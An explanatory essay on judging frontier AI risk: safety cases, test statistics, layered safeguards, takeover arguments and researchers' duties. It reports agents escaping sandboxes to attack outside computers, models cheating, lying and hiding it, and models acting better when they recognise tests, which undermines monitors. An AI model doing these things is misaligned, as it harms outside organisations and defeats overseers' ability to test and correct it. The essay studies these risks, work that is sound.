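One way to check an independent review is to compare dates, because a safety report finished after the company decided to launch cannot have influenced that decision. A review board that has approved every model on schedule may have been lucky with its models, but its approval is more likely a formality. Drills that always succeed are also likely to be a formality, because a drill hard enough to be useful will sometimes go badly. When one does, the company should be able to say what it changed afterwards.

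Outsiders can see to some extent who holds power in a company. They can see whether it has hired people from aviation or nuclear power, and whether those people can delay a launch or only advise on it. They can ask whether safety staff earn bonuses for launching on time. They can also learn from changes to the company's safety framework. Stelling and colleagues found commitments that had become weaker without a clear justification. Such weakening is much harder to hide when a company publishes each change with its reasons.

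Any of these signs will lose its value if managers make it a target. Staff who must file ten near-miss reports a month will file ten trivial ones. INPO's teams reduce this problem by watching people work, and an inspector at an AI laboratory could also interview managers and junior engineers separately. Both should be able to say who may stop a training run that night and how. If they name different people, or the engineer has never heard of the rule the manager describes, the rule is not working in practice.

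## Judging whether a risk can be managed

An engineer with the authority to stop a training run still needs to know when to use it. That depends on whether the safeguards around the model are good enough, and somebody has to make that judgment and defend it. Russell's phrase "neither minimal nor insuperable" is a judgment about AI in general, whereas safety engineers usually assess one system, one use and one kind of harm at a time, in steps that an outsider can check.

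### Six steps to a verdict

Suppose a company is training an agent on hacking tasks and worries that it will attack real computers, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. The company could proceed as follows:

1. Name the harm. "Misalignment" is too vague, because nobody can count it. "The agent gains access to another organisation's computers" will do. For the worst cases, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.
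2. Trace the paths to it. The agent might exploit a flaw in its sandbox (the closed computing environment it runs in), find a password that someone left within reach, or trick a member of staff.
3. Set a tolerable level before seeing any results, since a company that sets it afterwards will be tempted to choose one it has already met. Aviation regulators want a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. In OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the standard is that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which is not a number.
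4. List the measures and what they cost. OpenAI expanded its automated monitoring after the July breach, and estimates that this adds 20% to the computing cost of the activity it monitors, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). A company with OpenAI's revenue can afford that.
5. Show evidence that the measures work. A written procedure is not evidence, but a record of skilled attackers trying to get out of the sandbox and failing is.
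6. Say what would overturn the verdict, such as a single connection to an outside server.

A company that has completed these steps may find that the measures meet the level, that they don't, or that it can't tell. People often report the third result as if it were one of the other two.

### The safety case

Engineers set out this kind of reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to Feakins, Habli and Morgan's *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026).

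The main claim in a safety case might be that training this agent creates no unacceptable risk of a break-in elsewhere. Narrower claims support it, for example that the agent cannot reach the internet and that staff will notice if it tries. Each of these is supported by evidence, and an auditor can challenge the evidence or the step from evidence to claim. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines "safe enough" as not posing unacceptable risk, so somebody must first decide what risk is acceptable.

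*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of argument a developer can make: that a system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would stop it, that it is trustworthy even though it could do harm, or that credible AI advisers vouch for it. The first is the easiest to check, and it was enough while models were weak. It fails for hacking once a model can break into well-defended systems, an ability OpenAI could not rule out for its Astra model in August 2026. The developer must then show that the controls hold or that the model can be trusted, both of which are much harder to show.

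Anthropic published sketches of safety cases in 2024. It thought a mathematical guarantee was probably infeasible and a full case could easily run to hundreds of pages. Ideally, a case would put an upper bound on the probability of catastrophe.

#### OpenAI's proposal

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), OpenAI proposed that developers should have to produce "structured safety documentation" before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives scores for its results. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that anyone could yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, so the proposal would require less than a full safety case for now.

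卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, that OpenAI's guidelines require someone outside the training team to assess the risk independently and write a dissenting report that looks for holes in the argument. The team must reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the claims. If a new problem could invalidate the case, OpenAI must start a plan to pause every affected run.

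These are good rules, and by November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* also points out that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that he didn't know whether the plan would be enough, but that full implementation would be "miles ahead" of current practice.

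#### Objections to relying on safety cases

*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, AI Futures Project, 2026) opposes a scheme in which a company must halt only when auditors find its safety argument unconvincing. Westover compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, with brakes that may be worse than the driver thinks. A rule about dangerous deployments also misses other dangers, such as thieves stealing the recipe for a model that the company would never release.

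Westover mainly objects that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would then rely on unprincipled judgement while under pressure to let development continue, and companies would carry on as before "with a stamp of approval". Long, who studies safety engineering at the University of York, reaches a similar conclusion in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (2026). A safety engineer starts by defining the system's boundary and the conditions in which people will use it. Long thinks that anyone who tries this with a highly capable AI system soon runs into unsolved scientific problems. An initial boundary fails because an agent that can write programs, hire people and copy itself does not stay inside it.

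Even mature industries produce empty safety cases. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case had been finished not long before. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people responsible for the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years.

Westover shows that an approved safety case is weak evidence of safety. Asking for one can still be useful, because a developer who cannot write a convincing case has learned something important. But that helps only if the training run stops when the case fails. If training continues unless somebody proves it dangerous, a bad case has no consequences for the company.

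### How much clean tests prove

Most evidence in an AI safety case comes from tests. Even if an agent runs 300 times in varied situations and never tries to leave its sandbox, its failure rate could still be surprisingly high.

If the agent fails with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians find the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%, and rule out anything higher with 95% confidence. That value is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 300 clean runs, the developer can say only with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, since an agent that fails 1% of the time would still produce 300 clean runs about one time in 20.

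| Clean runs | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures this allows in 100,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 10,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |
| 3 million | One in a million | 0.1 |

To show a rate below one in a million, the developer needs three million clean runs. If each takes an hour, a thousand copies of the agent working in parallel would need 125 days. A rich company can manage that for short tasks. Making the runs independent is harder, because a thousand rewordings of the same test are closer to one test than to a thousand. A single failure raises the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so a developer who dismisses a failed run as a glitch makes the result look much better than it is.

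### How much layers add

A developer can accept a fairly unreliable measure if others back it up. OpenAI describes its protections as defence in depth, with four layers.

Suppose an agent has to get past a sandbox, a monitor and its own training not to break out, and each fails 10% of the time. If they fail independently, all three fail together in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of cases.

Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's failures have a common cause that defeats all three layers at once. Each layer fails in 10% of cases, so the common cause defeats all three in 1% of cases. Each layer also fails independently in another 9% of cases, which adds only 0.09³, or 0.07%. The total is about 1%, ten times the earlier rate, although each layer is as reliable as before. A fourth layer with the same weakness would hardly help. The developer would do better to look for whatever the layers share, such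 as an administrator's password that opens both the sandbox and the monitor's logs.

#### When the model recognises a test

Both calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. If it can tell the two apart and behaves better in tests, the 3/*n* rule still correctly bounds its failure rate in tests, but not in use. Suppose the agent recognises 270 of the 300 runs as tests and behaves well in those for that reason. Only the other 30 runs are then evidence about its behaviour in use, so the bound goes back up from 1% to 10%. If it recognises all 300, the developer has learned nothing about its behaviour in use, and more runs that it recognises as tests would not help.

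A model that detects it is being tested may pass its alignment evaluation, leave a hole in the sandbox unexploited and do nothing for the monitor to report. The developer then records failure rates that are too low for all three layers, and the errors share a single cause.

OpenAI's guidelines tell developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set thresholds that would block a run. They also say that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, because a model scored partly on its reasoning may learn to write whatever the grader rates highly. Both ideas are sensible, but developers can count only the cases where a model shows that it recognises a test, so the true number may be higher.

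Tests can also miss failures when a model is not deceiving anyone. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff who used a model on long tasks met failures that the company's evaluations before deployment had not captured. OpenAI paused access and built new tests. A model that works for longer has more opportunities to do something unwanted, and a short test does not include those extra opportunities.

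### The atmosphere and the Compton constant

Scientists once had to judge in advance whether an experiment might kill everyone. In the summer of 1942 Robert Oppenheimer brought a group of physicists to Berkeley to discuss an atomic bomb. Edward Teller suggested that the explosion might heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei. If that fusion released enough energy to make the surrounding air fuse too, the reaction would spread around the planet.

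The physicists knew what the harm would be and the main way it could happen. They could therefore reduce the problem to whether burning air would gain energy from fusion faster than it lost energy as radiation. Hans Bethe soon found that the losses would exceed the gains. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in a 1946 report, a year after the first test. Nobody had measured how fast the nitrogen reaction ran, so they used pessimistic values, and the losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. They nevertheless recommended further work, because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

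The novelist Pearl Buck interviewed Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, in 1959 and wrote that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. People attach that number to this story, but the 1946 report contains no such probability, and Bethe later maintained that ignition was impossible, not just improbable.

The philosopher Toby Ord points out that even a good calculation can be doubted, because the reasoning behind it may be flawed. Some of the same physicists' work on fusion led to the hydrogen bomb, and in 1954 the Castle Bravo test released 15 megatons instead of the expected six or so, because its designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would hardly react. *Probing the Improbable* (2010), by Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, argues that an estimate of risk should therefore include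 the chance that the argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance of disaster if it is. Suppose a safety case puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but one such argument in 1,000 contains a serious mistake, and a mistake would leave a 1% chance of disaster. The total chance is then about one in 100,000, which is ten thousand times the calculated figure.

#### The proposal for AI

In 2025 Max Tegmark, a physicist and the president of the Future of Life Institute, urged AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that people will lose control of the superintelligence the companies hope to build. His own estimate was above 90%. He told the *Guardian* that it was not enough for a company to feel good about its system, and he hoped that similar figures from several companies would create the political will for international safety rules.

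Tegmark bases this on *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), which he wrote with Joshua Engels, David Baek and Subhash Kantamneni. They treat supervision as a game between a weaker AI system, the guard, and a stronger one that it watches. Each player gets an Elo rating, as in chess, where a player rated 400 points below its opponent wins about 9% of the time. How much a general gap in ability matters depends on the task, so they measured this with language models in four games. They also calculated how well a chain of guards would do, in which each guard checks a slightly stronger system that becomes the next guard. At a general gap of 400 points, the best chain would succeed 51.7% of the time in a debating game, 13.5% in the party game Mafia, 10.0% in finding sabotaged code and 9.4% in a war game.

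This was an advance on asking people for hunches, because anyone can rerun the games or change the assumptions. But the results depend mostly on those assumptions. The model represents general ability as one number and treats each check as a contest that the guard wins or loses, while a real supervisor may watch for months and need to catch a system only once. It leaves out sandboxes and every other layer of protection, and it assumes that the stronger system is trying to win. The success rates also vary by a factor of more than five between games, and nobody knows which game most resembles supervising a superintelligence.

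The comparison with 1942 fails at the same point. The physicists could assume the worst case for every unknown quantity and still find that the fire would go out, whereas for AI the worst case for every unknown is that control fails. The 90% figure therefore depends on a very uncertain condition, and a company that published 1% by the same method would deserve no more trust.

### The dispute over advanced AI

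Experts disagree about whether people can manage the risk of AI systems more capable than themselves. Some readily say yes, some flatly say no, and others fall in between. Much of the disagreement is about whether developers can control a system's goals and whether they could try again after a failure.

#### Control over goals

People who quote Russell's "not insuperable" tend to leave out his condition that the field would have to do "a substantial amount of work" to rebuild the foundations of AI. Under the new foundations he proposes, a machine tries to satisfy people's preferences but starts out unsure what they are.

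He and three colleagues showed in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017) why this uncertainty could help. Suppose a machine estimates that an action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to its user and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth +2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the machine lets the user switch it off, and the user does so only when the action is bad, the average is 0.6 × 10, or +6. The machine therefore does better by letting the user switch it off, even without a rule requiring it to.

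The result depends on the machine staying unsure and the user judging well. If the machine becomes certain that the action is worth +10, it gains nothing by waiting, and if it expects the user to make mistakes, it may do better to ignore the user. Eliezer Yudkowsky has objected that a machine that has learned all it can about people's preferences, and still has them slightly wrong, no longer has a reason to accept correction. Frontier developers have not rebuilt their systems on this basis. By Russell's standard, researchers might learn to manage the risk from the systems these developers build if they change the method.

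Yudkowsky and Nate Soares agree with Russell about current methods. They argue that developers grow an AI system more than they design it, by adjusting billions of numbers until its behaviour scores well, and that many different goals would produce the same good scores. They compare this with human evolution, which selected for having children but produced people who like ice cream and use contraception. They draw a harsher conclusion than Russell does because they doubt that anyone will find a better method before the companies succeed with the current one.

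LeCun agrees that language models are the wrong foundation, but he thinks this makes them less dangerous. He expects more capable systems to use a different design, in which a machine plans its actions to meet an objective and engineers build in further objectives as guardrails. This design would address the complaint that nobody chooses a language model's goals, but it depends on engineers specifying guardrails that omit nothing important, which Russell thinks they cannot do.

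#### A second chance after failure

LeCun also expects engineers to make AI safe the way they made jet engines safe, by building and improving it over many years. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, develop this view further in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to take decades to spread through the economy, because organisations change slowly even when models improve quickly. That would leave time to correct mistakes. They also want governments to invest in resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from many kinds of harm.

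Yudkowsky and Soares argue that none of this works once an AI system is strong enough to overpower people. Developers can study the failures of weaker systems, but in their view one failure at that level would be catastrophic. The first system that strong would therefore have to work on the first try, with all the evidence coming from weaker ones. Their argument is strongest if the change is sudden. People would get more than one try if there were many systems of similar ability, and if several years passed between AI being able to hack a company and being able to defeat a government.

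Paul Christiano takes a position between these. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training technique behind ChatGPT, and later led safety work at the American government's AI centre. He now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. From 9 to 11 November 2026 he gave three public lectures in Toronto, speaking only for himself. In the transcript from Christiano and Wiblin, he says there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". By a takeover he means that AI systems would make the decisions and people would be powerless to stop them.

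His evidence comes from current systems. Training rewards high scores, so models learn to pursue them, increasingly by cheating and lying. When developers penalise the cheating, models sometimes learn to hide it. He thinks the breach of Hugging Face followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would, except that the agents did not treat people as obstacles and were not trying to take over completely. The similarity is a fair reason to study the incident closely, but those two missing elements are most of what separates a break-in from a takeover, and nobody has yet seen either of them outside controlled tests.

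Christiano also expects less time for learning than Narayanan and Kapoor do. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports his argument that AI produced a surge of mathematical results in October, and that research on AI itself could speed up in the same way. He acknowledged that machine learning is messier than mathematics and needs more computing power for its experiments. We may know within a year or two whether AI research speeds up like this.

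#### Whether anyone can give a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. They considered three ways to justify a probability. An insurer uses past cases, but there are no past cases of extinction by AI. An astronomer can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike from a physical model, but nobody has such a model for AI. That leaves personal judgement, and nobody can check whether a forecaster is good at predicting events this rare. A forecasting tournament in 2022 supports their argument. After months of discussion, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, while the median forecaster with an excellent record on ordinary questions gave 0.38%.

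Christiano concedes nearly all of this. He told his audience that there was no quantitative model and no set of comparable cases, and that any number was somebody's subjective opinion. He then estimated that if people built AI as quickly as they could and in the easiest way, the chance of a takeover would be "something like a coin flip". He hoped the true figure was much lower, because he did not expect people to do that, but he thought the risk would stay exceptionally high even with realistic policies.

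In his introduction to the lectures, the podcaster Rob Wiblin already loosens the condition by restating the figure as perhaps 50% "if we don't take significant additional precautions", which sounds like a forecast for the present course. Christiano gave no number for that course, but he did say that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. Cancer causes about a quarter of deaths in Canada, so his statement, taken literally, implies a chance of at least one in five.

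Narayanan and Kapoor are right that risk estimates such as Tegmark's 90% shouldn't be relied on much. Their argument doesn't show that the risk is manageable, though, because a claim that safety measures keep it below some level needs evidence just as much as a claim that it is high. Neither LeCun's confidence that the risk can be managed nor Tegmark's estimate has enough evidence behind it.

#### Christiano's remedies

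Christiano wants developers to be open about what they find, to agree on shared safety standards and, with governments, to coordinate internationally. He would probably slow down now, because he thinks a later pause might not work (thezvi, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). The laboratories' security is poor, so if one built a very powerful system and then delayed using it, somebody might steal the system or the method for making it. He also fears that current risk assessment would not detect problems in time. He would therefore pause work on better algorithms until security and alignment have caught up.

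Paul Christiano is also modest about his own research. His non-profit, the Alignment Research Center, is working on a theoretical fallback in case today's methods fail, and he puts the fallback's chance of success closer to 10% than to 50%, according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*.

### The developers' own verdicts

Developers publish their verdicts on a new model in a system card, a report on its tests and safeguards. In a system card of September 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as "low". In its pilot report on sabotage in October 2025, it had found a very low but not completely negligible risk that Claude Opus 4 would contribute to a catastrophe through its own misaligned actions. METR reviewed that report and broadly agreed with the verdict, though not with every argument for it.

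Anthropic's "low" and Christiano's "coin flip" could both be right. Anthropic judged one model with its current safeguards, while Christiano was talking about everything that all developers might build over several years, including systems far more capable than today's. Small risks accumulate over many models, as they do over many launches. If each new frontier model carried a 1% risk of catastrophe (an invented figure that many people would call low), 20 of them would carry a combined risk of about 18%.

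The word "low" is also too vague. When the description of a risk changes from "very low" to "low", readers can't tell whether the risk itself has doubled, grown a hundredfold or not changed at all. One person may take "low" to mean one in 20 and another one in a million, and a developer would need very different evidence for each. Anthropic should give a numerical estimate, even if it is a range covering several orders of magnitude.

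OpenAI's statements on Astra are easier to use. In August it said that the model might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability, a classification that triggered specific controls. The classification measures the model's ability to cause harm but doesn't cover how likely it is to do so. OpenAI acknowledged in November that it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm" and therefore depends heavily on sandboxes and other security during research. In safety-case terms, this is a control argument, which OpenAI relies on because it cannot yet show that the model is trustworthy. Its decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that its internal assessments can at least go against a release.

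Each of these verdicts comes from a company that benefits if the risk is judged manageable, so the evidence for a verdict matters more than the verdict itself. The companies may still be right, and no outsider knows the models as well as they do.

### When no judgement is possible

For the most capable systems, an honest assessor will often have to report that the evidence doesn't settle whether the risk can be managed. In October 2026, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, acknowledged that capabilities had advanced faster than several risk management practices. Inconclusive evidence doesn't show that a system is dangerous, but if the possible harm is irreversible, a developer who proceeds anyway is risking other people's safety on a guess.

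One reasonable response is to take a smaller step that will produce evidence. In August OpenAI held off on its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it did smaller training runs to see how the model behaved and whether the safeguards worked. The small runs took time and money, but a failure in one of them would probably have been easier to contain. This approach works when the small system resembles the large one. If the dangerous behaviour appears only at full scale, clean small runs could lead researchers to conclude wrongly that the large run is safe.

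A developer can also limit the damage a failure could do without knowing how likely the failure is. OpenAI now thinks that frontier training should take place with no live internet access. Developers can take this precaution without knowing the model's goals, and it guards against mistakes as well as deliberate misbehavior. Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience has the same advantage, since better protected hospitals and power grids are worth having whoever is right about AI.

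As a stopgap, Westover suggests blunt limits that require no risk assessment. Companies could be barred from using a model for AI research until six months after making it, or governments could cap the computing power used for such research. The six months are arbitrary, and the rule would hold back safe models along with dangerous ones. But an inspector could check whether a company had waited six months, even if experts never agreed on the model's safety case. Westover accepts that pausing has its own dangers, because an adversary might catch up and people would wait longer for the benefits of AI. Someone who is unsure about the risk of going ahead should be equally open about the risk of waiting.

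On 30 November OpenAI's leaders proposed limits for the whole industry. Developers would have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before building systems above an agreed capability threshold, and the first threshold would depend on whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). This puts the burden of proof on developers, but the proposed measure of capability is weak. It is mainly perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore far exceed the intended threshold without its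 score showing it. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.

A hold, like a verdict, needs a stated condition for reversing it. A laboratory that waits for "more confidence" will probably decide it has enough when a competitor releases something. It could instead commit to resuming when, for instance, an outside team has spent a month trying and failing to get an agent out of the new sandbox. If nobody at the laboratory can describe a result that would justify resuming, more tests won't solve the problem, and its staff should consider whether Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the laboratory's method.

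## Working out what researchers owe

When a laboratory can't show that a risk is manageable, its staff need to know what that requires of each of them. Russell wrote that the AI community must own the risks, but individual people have to run tests and turn down contracts, and their obligations differ.

### Five grounds for a duty

A person may have a duty to do something about a risk because they helped cause it, know about it, can reduce it, profit from it, or belong to a profession that has promised to deal with it.

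Causing harm is the most familiar ground for responsibility, but it is hard to apply in large organisations. In 1980 the political scientist Dennis Thompson described "the problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government decision that nobody can say who is responsible for it. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum later applied the idea to software, which teams write in pieces and combine with components made by others. A frontier model is an extreme case, since it also relies on methods that academics published years before the company existed. Thompson still held individuals responsible for their own contributions, and rejected both blaming whoever is at the top and blaming everyone equally. It is also easier to assign work beforehand than blame afterwards. A company that can't agree on who caused a breach can still name an engineer to check the network barrier before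 the next test.

The philosopher Heather Douglas has written the best-known account of what scientists owe because of what they know, in a 2003 article and then in her book *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009). She starts with two faults anyone can commit, recklessness (knowingly imposing an unreasonable risk on others) and negligence (failing to foresee a risk that a reasonable person would have foreseen). Douglas argues that scientists have the same duty as everyone else to avoid both, because knowledge, though valuable, is not valuable enough to cancel that duty. She rejects the claim, made by some scientists, that their job of finding the truth excuses them from worrying about consequences. Scientists could leave that worrying to outsiders, but the outsiders would need the power to redirect or stop research. By her reasoning, an AI researcher who says that consequences are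 society's business should be ready to accept inspectors with that power.

The harms a reasonable researcher could foresee depend on when they did the work. Nobody can blame someone who studied neural networks in 1990 for the break-ins of 2026, but a person who trains hacking agents today has read about them. Negligence also matters because, if only actual knowledge created duties, a company could avoid those duties by not looking for dangers.

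Being able to reduce a risk can create a duty to do so, even for people who did nothing to cause it, such as a security expert who notices a hole in another laboratory's sandbox. If ability were enough on its own, people would owe too much, because almost anyone could do something about almost any danger, so the burden of helping has to count as well. Profit supports a duty to pay. Founders, shareholders and engineers with company shares gain from a risk that falls partly on strangers, so it is fair that they pay to reduce it, even if some of them don't know how to test a model.

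Researchers' professional duties are the easiest to look up. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large international society of computing professionals, revised its Code of Ethics in 2018. Under the code, members should take "extraordinary care" to identify and mitigate the risks of machine-learning systems. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its makers should reassess them frequently as the system changes in use, or not deploy it. Members should also report signs of danger, and may have to blow the whistle if their leaders do nothing.

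The rule about unpredictable systems clearly covers frontier models, since OpenAI reported failures in use that its tests had missed. But the rule concerns deployment, so it offers less guidance on a model that breaks out during training. The ACM can do little more than expel a member, and people can train models without being members, whereas a doctor who loses her licence has to stop practising. The code is more useful as evidence of what computing professionals expect of one another, which anyone applying Douglas's test of negligence needs to know.

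### How 272 experts assigned responsibility

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest attempt to find out whom experts hold responsible. It used a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds in which participants see one another's anonymous answers and reasons and can then revise their own. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries took part, and 214 completed all three rounds. They considered 24 risks, from discrimination to weapons, and seven types of actor, including developers, companies that deploy AI, governments and the public.

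The study defined responsibility by three things:

- *Obligation* is how far an actor should take the lead in addressing the risk.
- *Capability* is how far it has the skills and resources to do so.
- *Causal influence* is how far it causes or contributes to the harm.

The experts combined all three into one score from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). They rated only the risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people assessed each one. The researchers recorded a consensus when at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median and more than 60% were equal to it.

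The experts gave developers of general-purpose models a median score of 4 or 5 on nearly all 24 risks, and reached consensus on most of these. Governments, regulators and standards bodies scored similarly, and at least one participant thought they were more responsible than companies. Members of the public mostly scored 2 or 3, although the experts thought the public and AI users were the most vulnerable. Saeri and colleagues explain that developers scored highly because the same model can help with cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons, so a safeguard in the model can reduce many risks at once. A company that deploys the model may act too late or on too small a scale.

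The explanation is convincing, but the scores are weaker evidence than they seem. The definition includes what an actor *should* do, so the study measured moral opinion as well as technical judgement. A score of 5 could mean that a developer causes the risk, is best placed to fix it, or ought to act first. The participants were specialists in AI risk, some of whom had nominated themselves, and 79% came from Europe or North America. People who chose to study the dangers of AI may be more willing than others to hold its developers responsible. The study also rated organisations, so it doesn't show how a company's responsibility divides among its staff.

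### From the doctoral student to the head of the laboratory

The five grounds suggest a rough rule for individuals. People owe more the more they contribute to a risk, know about it, can change it and gain from it, and less the more they would have to sacrifice to act.

| Person | What they owe | What they can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Doctoral student | Learning how their methods could fail or help someone do harm, and reporting results honestly | A thesis topic, or a request to leave a bad result out of a paper |
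| University professor | Teaching safety along with methods, weighing the dangers of publishing, and backing students who object | Funding that lets a company suppress safety findings |
| Company engineer | Knowing what their part of the system is for, testing it honestly and reporting faults | Signing a safety claim they don't believe, or making a test easier after a model fails it |
| Head of a laboratory | Paying for safety work, setting conditions for stopping, accepting outside checks and supporting laws that bind the company | A launch, a contract or an investor's deadline |

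Students owe the least because they usually cause little of the risk, earn little from it and depend on a supervisor for money and references. They have the most freedom when they choose a research group, and refusing work gets harder every year after that. A student whose work has nothing to do with frontier models has no greater duty regarding them than any other informed citizen.

Tenured professors have little excuse for silence, because they can hardly lose their jobs for saying unwelcome things. They may also contribute more to the risk than they think, because many of their students go on to work for frontier developers. Professors omit part of the subject if they teach these students how to make agents more capable but leave it to employers to teach them how agents fail.

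Company engineers often know things that outsiders can't find out, so their honesty is especially important. Refusing to sign one document is a smaller step than resigning, but it can still get an engineer fired. If she is on a work visa, she may then have to leave the country, and it would be unfair to expect as much courage from her as from a colleague whose shares have made him rich. Employers can reduce this risk. In March 2026 Anthropic published new rules for staff who suspect a breach of its safety policy, with more ways to report and the option of asking informally first (Anthropic, 2026).

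All five grounds apply to the head of a frontier laboratory. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that requires directors to balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. Duty to shareholders is therefore a weaker excuse for its leaders than for most company heads. Those leaders also can't meet their own obligations by hiring conscientious engineers, because an engineer who tests a model well doesn't control the budget or the launch date.

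### Three common excuses

#### Deployers or governments are responsible

Other people are often responsible too, but that does not relieve the developer of responsibility. If a landlord doesn't install a smoke alarm and a tenant smokes in bed, both have done something wrong. The experts in the Delphi study likewise gave both developers and governments high scores for responsibility for the same risks. Saeri and colleagues say sharing responsibility can help because each actor can add a layer of protection. They also warn that it can create an "accountability sink", in which nobody carries out a duty that everyone shares.

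The excuse that someone else is responsible for safety is strongest when the deployer made the decisive choice. A hospital that lets a general chatbot set drug doses without checking them can't put all the blame on the chatbot's maker. The excuse fails when deployers could neither see nor fix the flaw. A company that leaves safety to the law also loses the excuse if it lobbies to weaken the law, and the study lists such lobbying among the temptations of a competitive market.

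#### One person makes no difference

The philosopher Jonathan Glover answered this excuse in 1975 with a story about a hundred bandits who rob a hundred villagers, each of whom has a bowl of a hundred beans. If every bandit steals one bowl, each has plainly robbed somebody. If every bandit instead takes one bean from each bowl, no villager would notice the loss of any single bean, but the villagers still go hungry and the bandits still end up with all the food. It must therefore be a mistake to excuse every bandit on the grounds that nobody would notice one missing bean.

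Small chances add up in the same way. Suppose a project has a 1% chance of killing a million people, and an engineer's extra week of testing lowers it to 0.9999%. That one-in-a-million reduction saves one life on average. Hardly anyone could detect it, but most people would think the week well spent. The figures are invented, and nobody can measure a real engineer's effect so precisely. They show only that an effect can be too small to notice and still be worth a lot.

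Sometimes one person makes no difference, because the harm would have happened anyway. The philosopher Christopher Kutz discusses the bombing of Dresden in 1945 in *Complicity* (2000). So many aircraft took part that the city would have burned even if any one of them had been absent. Kutz holds that each airman was still accountable for the firestorm, because he had deliberately joined a shared plan to cause it. If Kutz is right, the engineer has to defend the project itself and can't excuse her part in it by showing that she made no difference.

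#### Someone else will build it anyway

Bernard Williams gave the classic version of this argument in 1973. George, a chemist who needs work, is offered a job at a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. He opposes such weapons, but if he declines, the job will go to a man who would pursue the research with more zeal. If only consequences matter, George should obviously accept. Williams objected that this reasoning treats George's deepest commitments as just one more consideration to weigh, and ignores the difference between what George does and what other people do.

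The argument that someone else would do the work anyway is weaker than it sounds for an ordinary job. A getaway driver isn't excused because the gang had another driver. If a laboratory could replace an engineer with someone just as good, her work adds little to either danger or safety, so she can't dismiss the harm on those grounds and still take credit for the good. She needs to show how she would act differently from her replacement, for example by reporting a failed test that he would ignore. George can do this, since the other candidate is keener on the weapons than he is.

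### Whether careful people should build first

A whole company can make George's argument that if powerful AI is coming regardless, careful people should build it before careless people do. This is the strongest version of the argument because it gives the company a purpose in building AI as well as an excuse for doing so.

Many of the people who built the atomic bomb reasoned this way, because they feared that Germany would have one first. By the end of 1944 the Allies had good evidence that it would not. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project, but nearly everyone else stayed until the bomb was ready, even though their original reason for building it no longer held.

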